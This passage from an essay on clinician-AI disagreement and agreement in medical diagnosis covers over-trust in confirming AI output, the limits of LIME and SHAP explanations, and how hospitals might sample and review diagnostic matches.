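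Waiting for a second opinion can also harm the patient. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician prefers to monitor the patient. Treatment works only if it starts promptly, and a second physician might propose a third treatment, in which case a majority vote would be little help. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the first physician might do better to reconsider her plan in light of the program's output, perhaps choosing a shorter course of the drug. They also say that the usual approaches to disagreement, including Kempt and Nagel's rule, share certain assumptions, one of which is that agreement is unproblematic.

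### Explanations as a check on the reasons

If a physician could see why an algorithm agreed with her, she might be able to tell good matches from bad ones. Jongsma and Sand mention this as an alternative to asking a second physician about everything. Many researchers are trying to make AI systems interpretable so that physicians can compare their own reasons with the evidence the system used.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses pneumonia because of a white patch in the left lung, and an algorithm agrees. If an explanation showed that the algorithm had responded to a marker in the corner of the X-ray instead, she could disregard its agreement.

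It is less clear what she should conclude if the explanation highlights the same white patch. Her reasons and the algorithm's seem to match, which is what Jongsma and Sand want her to establish. The match gives her some assurance that the algorithm used a genuine indicator, but she already had that evidence, so it may add little. Jongsma and Sand worry that two parties might agree for different reasons, but different reasons are a strength if both are good. They are a problem when they conflict, for example if her patch is in a part of the lung that the algorithm treated as healthy.

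An explanation of the algorithm's output can help only if it tends to look different when the algorithm and the physician agree on a wrong diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel doubt that current methods provide reasons at all. One method they discuss, LIME, approximates a complex model near a single case to list the features that most influenced the output. They concede that such a list comes close to what we mean by reasons. However, the system has found correlations, not causes, and the physician has to use her own assumptions to turn the list into a medical argument. If she already believes the patient has pneumonia, she will tend to supply an argument for pneumonia.

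The experimental evidence supports their doubts. The Swedish physicians saw explanations produced by a similar method, SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the output. In interviews, they expressed considerably more trust in the AI when it came with explanations. But Rosenbacke found that when the AI agreed with a wrong diagnosis, they seemed to trust it blindly, whether or not it gave an explanation. They made little effort to understand the explanation unless the AI contradicted them. Since almost nobody corrected a false confirmation, the rise in accuracy from 53 to 57 per cent must have come almost entirely from cases where the AI disagreed with the physician.

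In the melanoma experiment, clinicians rated their trust in each piece of explained advice from 1 to 10. When they and the AI had both been wrong, clinicians changed their diagnosis only 2.3 per cent of the time if their trust was above 8. When their trust was below 4, they were almost as likely to change a diagnosis that both had got right as one that both had got wrong: they changed 40.5 per cent of the right ones and half of the wrong ones.

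Rosenbacke's review of ten earlier studies found that explanations usually raised clinicians' trust, although in two studies they could lower it, especially when clinicians could not understand them. More trust helps only if the AI is right. The thesis cites an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which people trusted a system about as much when its explanations conveyed nothing about how it worked as when they were genuine. Campagner and colleagues warn that persuasive explanations can increase deference. They prefer systems that present alternative hypotheses or indicate how reliable the output is for the case at hand.

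Showing an alternative diagnosis seems especially useful when the algorithm agrees with the physician. If she has already diagnosed pneumonia, a screen that reads "pneumonia, because of the patch in the left lung" gives her no reason to look again. If the screen also lists a tumour as the next most likely cause and marks the edge of the patch that would suggest one, she has something specific to check. None of these experiments tested whether physicians would check it.

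Explained advice was not generally more accurate than the tie-breaking procedure either. In four of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, some people received advice with explanations, in 16 versions overall. The procedure was more accurate than 11 of these, about equal to two and less accurate than three. Those three all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people did hardly better than chance, so the tie-breakers were little use. For the melanoma diagnoses, explained advice was no better than plain advice, while the procedure raised accuracy by about three points.

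Better explanations may be possible. But on this evidence, a hospital should not accept matches more readily just because its program provides explanations, unless it has tested its physicians and found that they reject more wrong matches than right ones after reading the explanations.

### Which agreements to review

A hospital can accept every match, review every match, or review some of them. In the two examples, suppose that a review catches 80 per cent of wrong matches, further tests settle any objection raised in the review, and physicians still resolve 90 per cent of disagreements correctly.

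| Per 1,000 films | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left if the hospital accepts all matches | 46 | 110 |
| Errors left if it reviews all matches | 30 | 30 |
| Matches it must review | 740 | 900 |
| Reviews for each error avoided | 46 | 11 |

If errors are independent, a hospital that reviewed every case would do 46 reviews for each error it avoided. That might be worthwhile for a suspected cancer but hardly for a suspected sprain. Reviewing every case looks much more attractive if errors are shared. Kempt and Nagel's policy and the one that Jongsma and Sand derive from it could each be right for a different hospital.

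The form of the review matters as much as the number. Once the algorithm and the first physician agree, a second physician's vote cannot change the majority, so her objection must lead to a discussion or a test. Her objection will also often be wrong. If she is right about 80 per cent of films and errs independently, she will object to 16 of the 20 wrong matches in the first example, but also to 144 of the 720 right ones, so a diagnosis she objects to is still 90 per cent likely to be right. Somebody then has to examine 160 patients again to find 16 errors. If physicians gave way to her objections without checking, they would do far more harm than good.

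Another physician may also make the same error, especially one with the same training. A CT scan, a laboratory test or the patient's later history is a better check.

Before choosing, a hospital needs to know which column of the table describes it, and it can find out by reviewing a random sample of matches. Among 300 matches, it should expect about 8 wrong ones if errors are independent and about 33 if the algorithm repeats half of the physician's errors, so a sample of that size is usually enough to distinguish the two cases. The sample must include matches on "healthy", because errors there are the least likely to be discovered otherwise. A patient wrongly treated for pneumonia will come back when they don't improve, but one whose tumour both the physician and the algorithm missed may not return for months.

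Random sampling protects few of the patients in the sample period, because most wrong matches are not sampled. The hospital should also individually review matches where a mistake would do grave harm, or where it already knows that matches are unreliable. Matches are unreliable, for example, when the patient is unlike those on whom the program was tested, or when the result is positive for a rare disease, since the patient can still be more likely to be well than ill even when two good readers agree. If treatment is urgent, as with the blood clot, physicians can begin it and review the match afterwards.

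This mixed policy still saves most of the time that the rule of disagreement saves. If a hospital in the first example reviewed 5 per cent of its matches at random and another 10 per cent because of the stakes, it would add about 111 reviews to the 260 disagreements. Reviewing every match would add 740. The policy also answers part of Jongsma and Sand's objection, because the physician can point to recent evidence about matches of the same kind. They recommend training physicians to watch for a decline in an AI system's accuracy and data quality, and regular samples would provide the figures for this.

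Rosenbacke and colleagues more modestly recommend that physicians decide before they consult the AI, receive reminders that both may be wrong, and examine explanations critically. The value of the reminders is hard to judge because warnings had very uneven effects in Vicente and Matute's experiments with students and online workers. Physicians would also soon stop reading a reminder that appeared after every match. It would probably help more if it appeared only for the kinds of match that had proved unreliable in the hospital's own samples, and showed how often those matches had been wrong.
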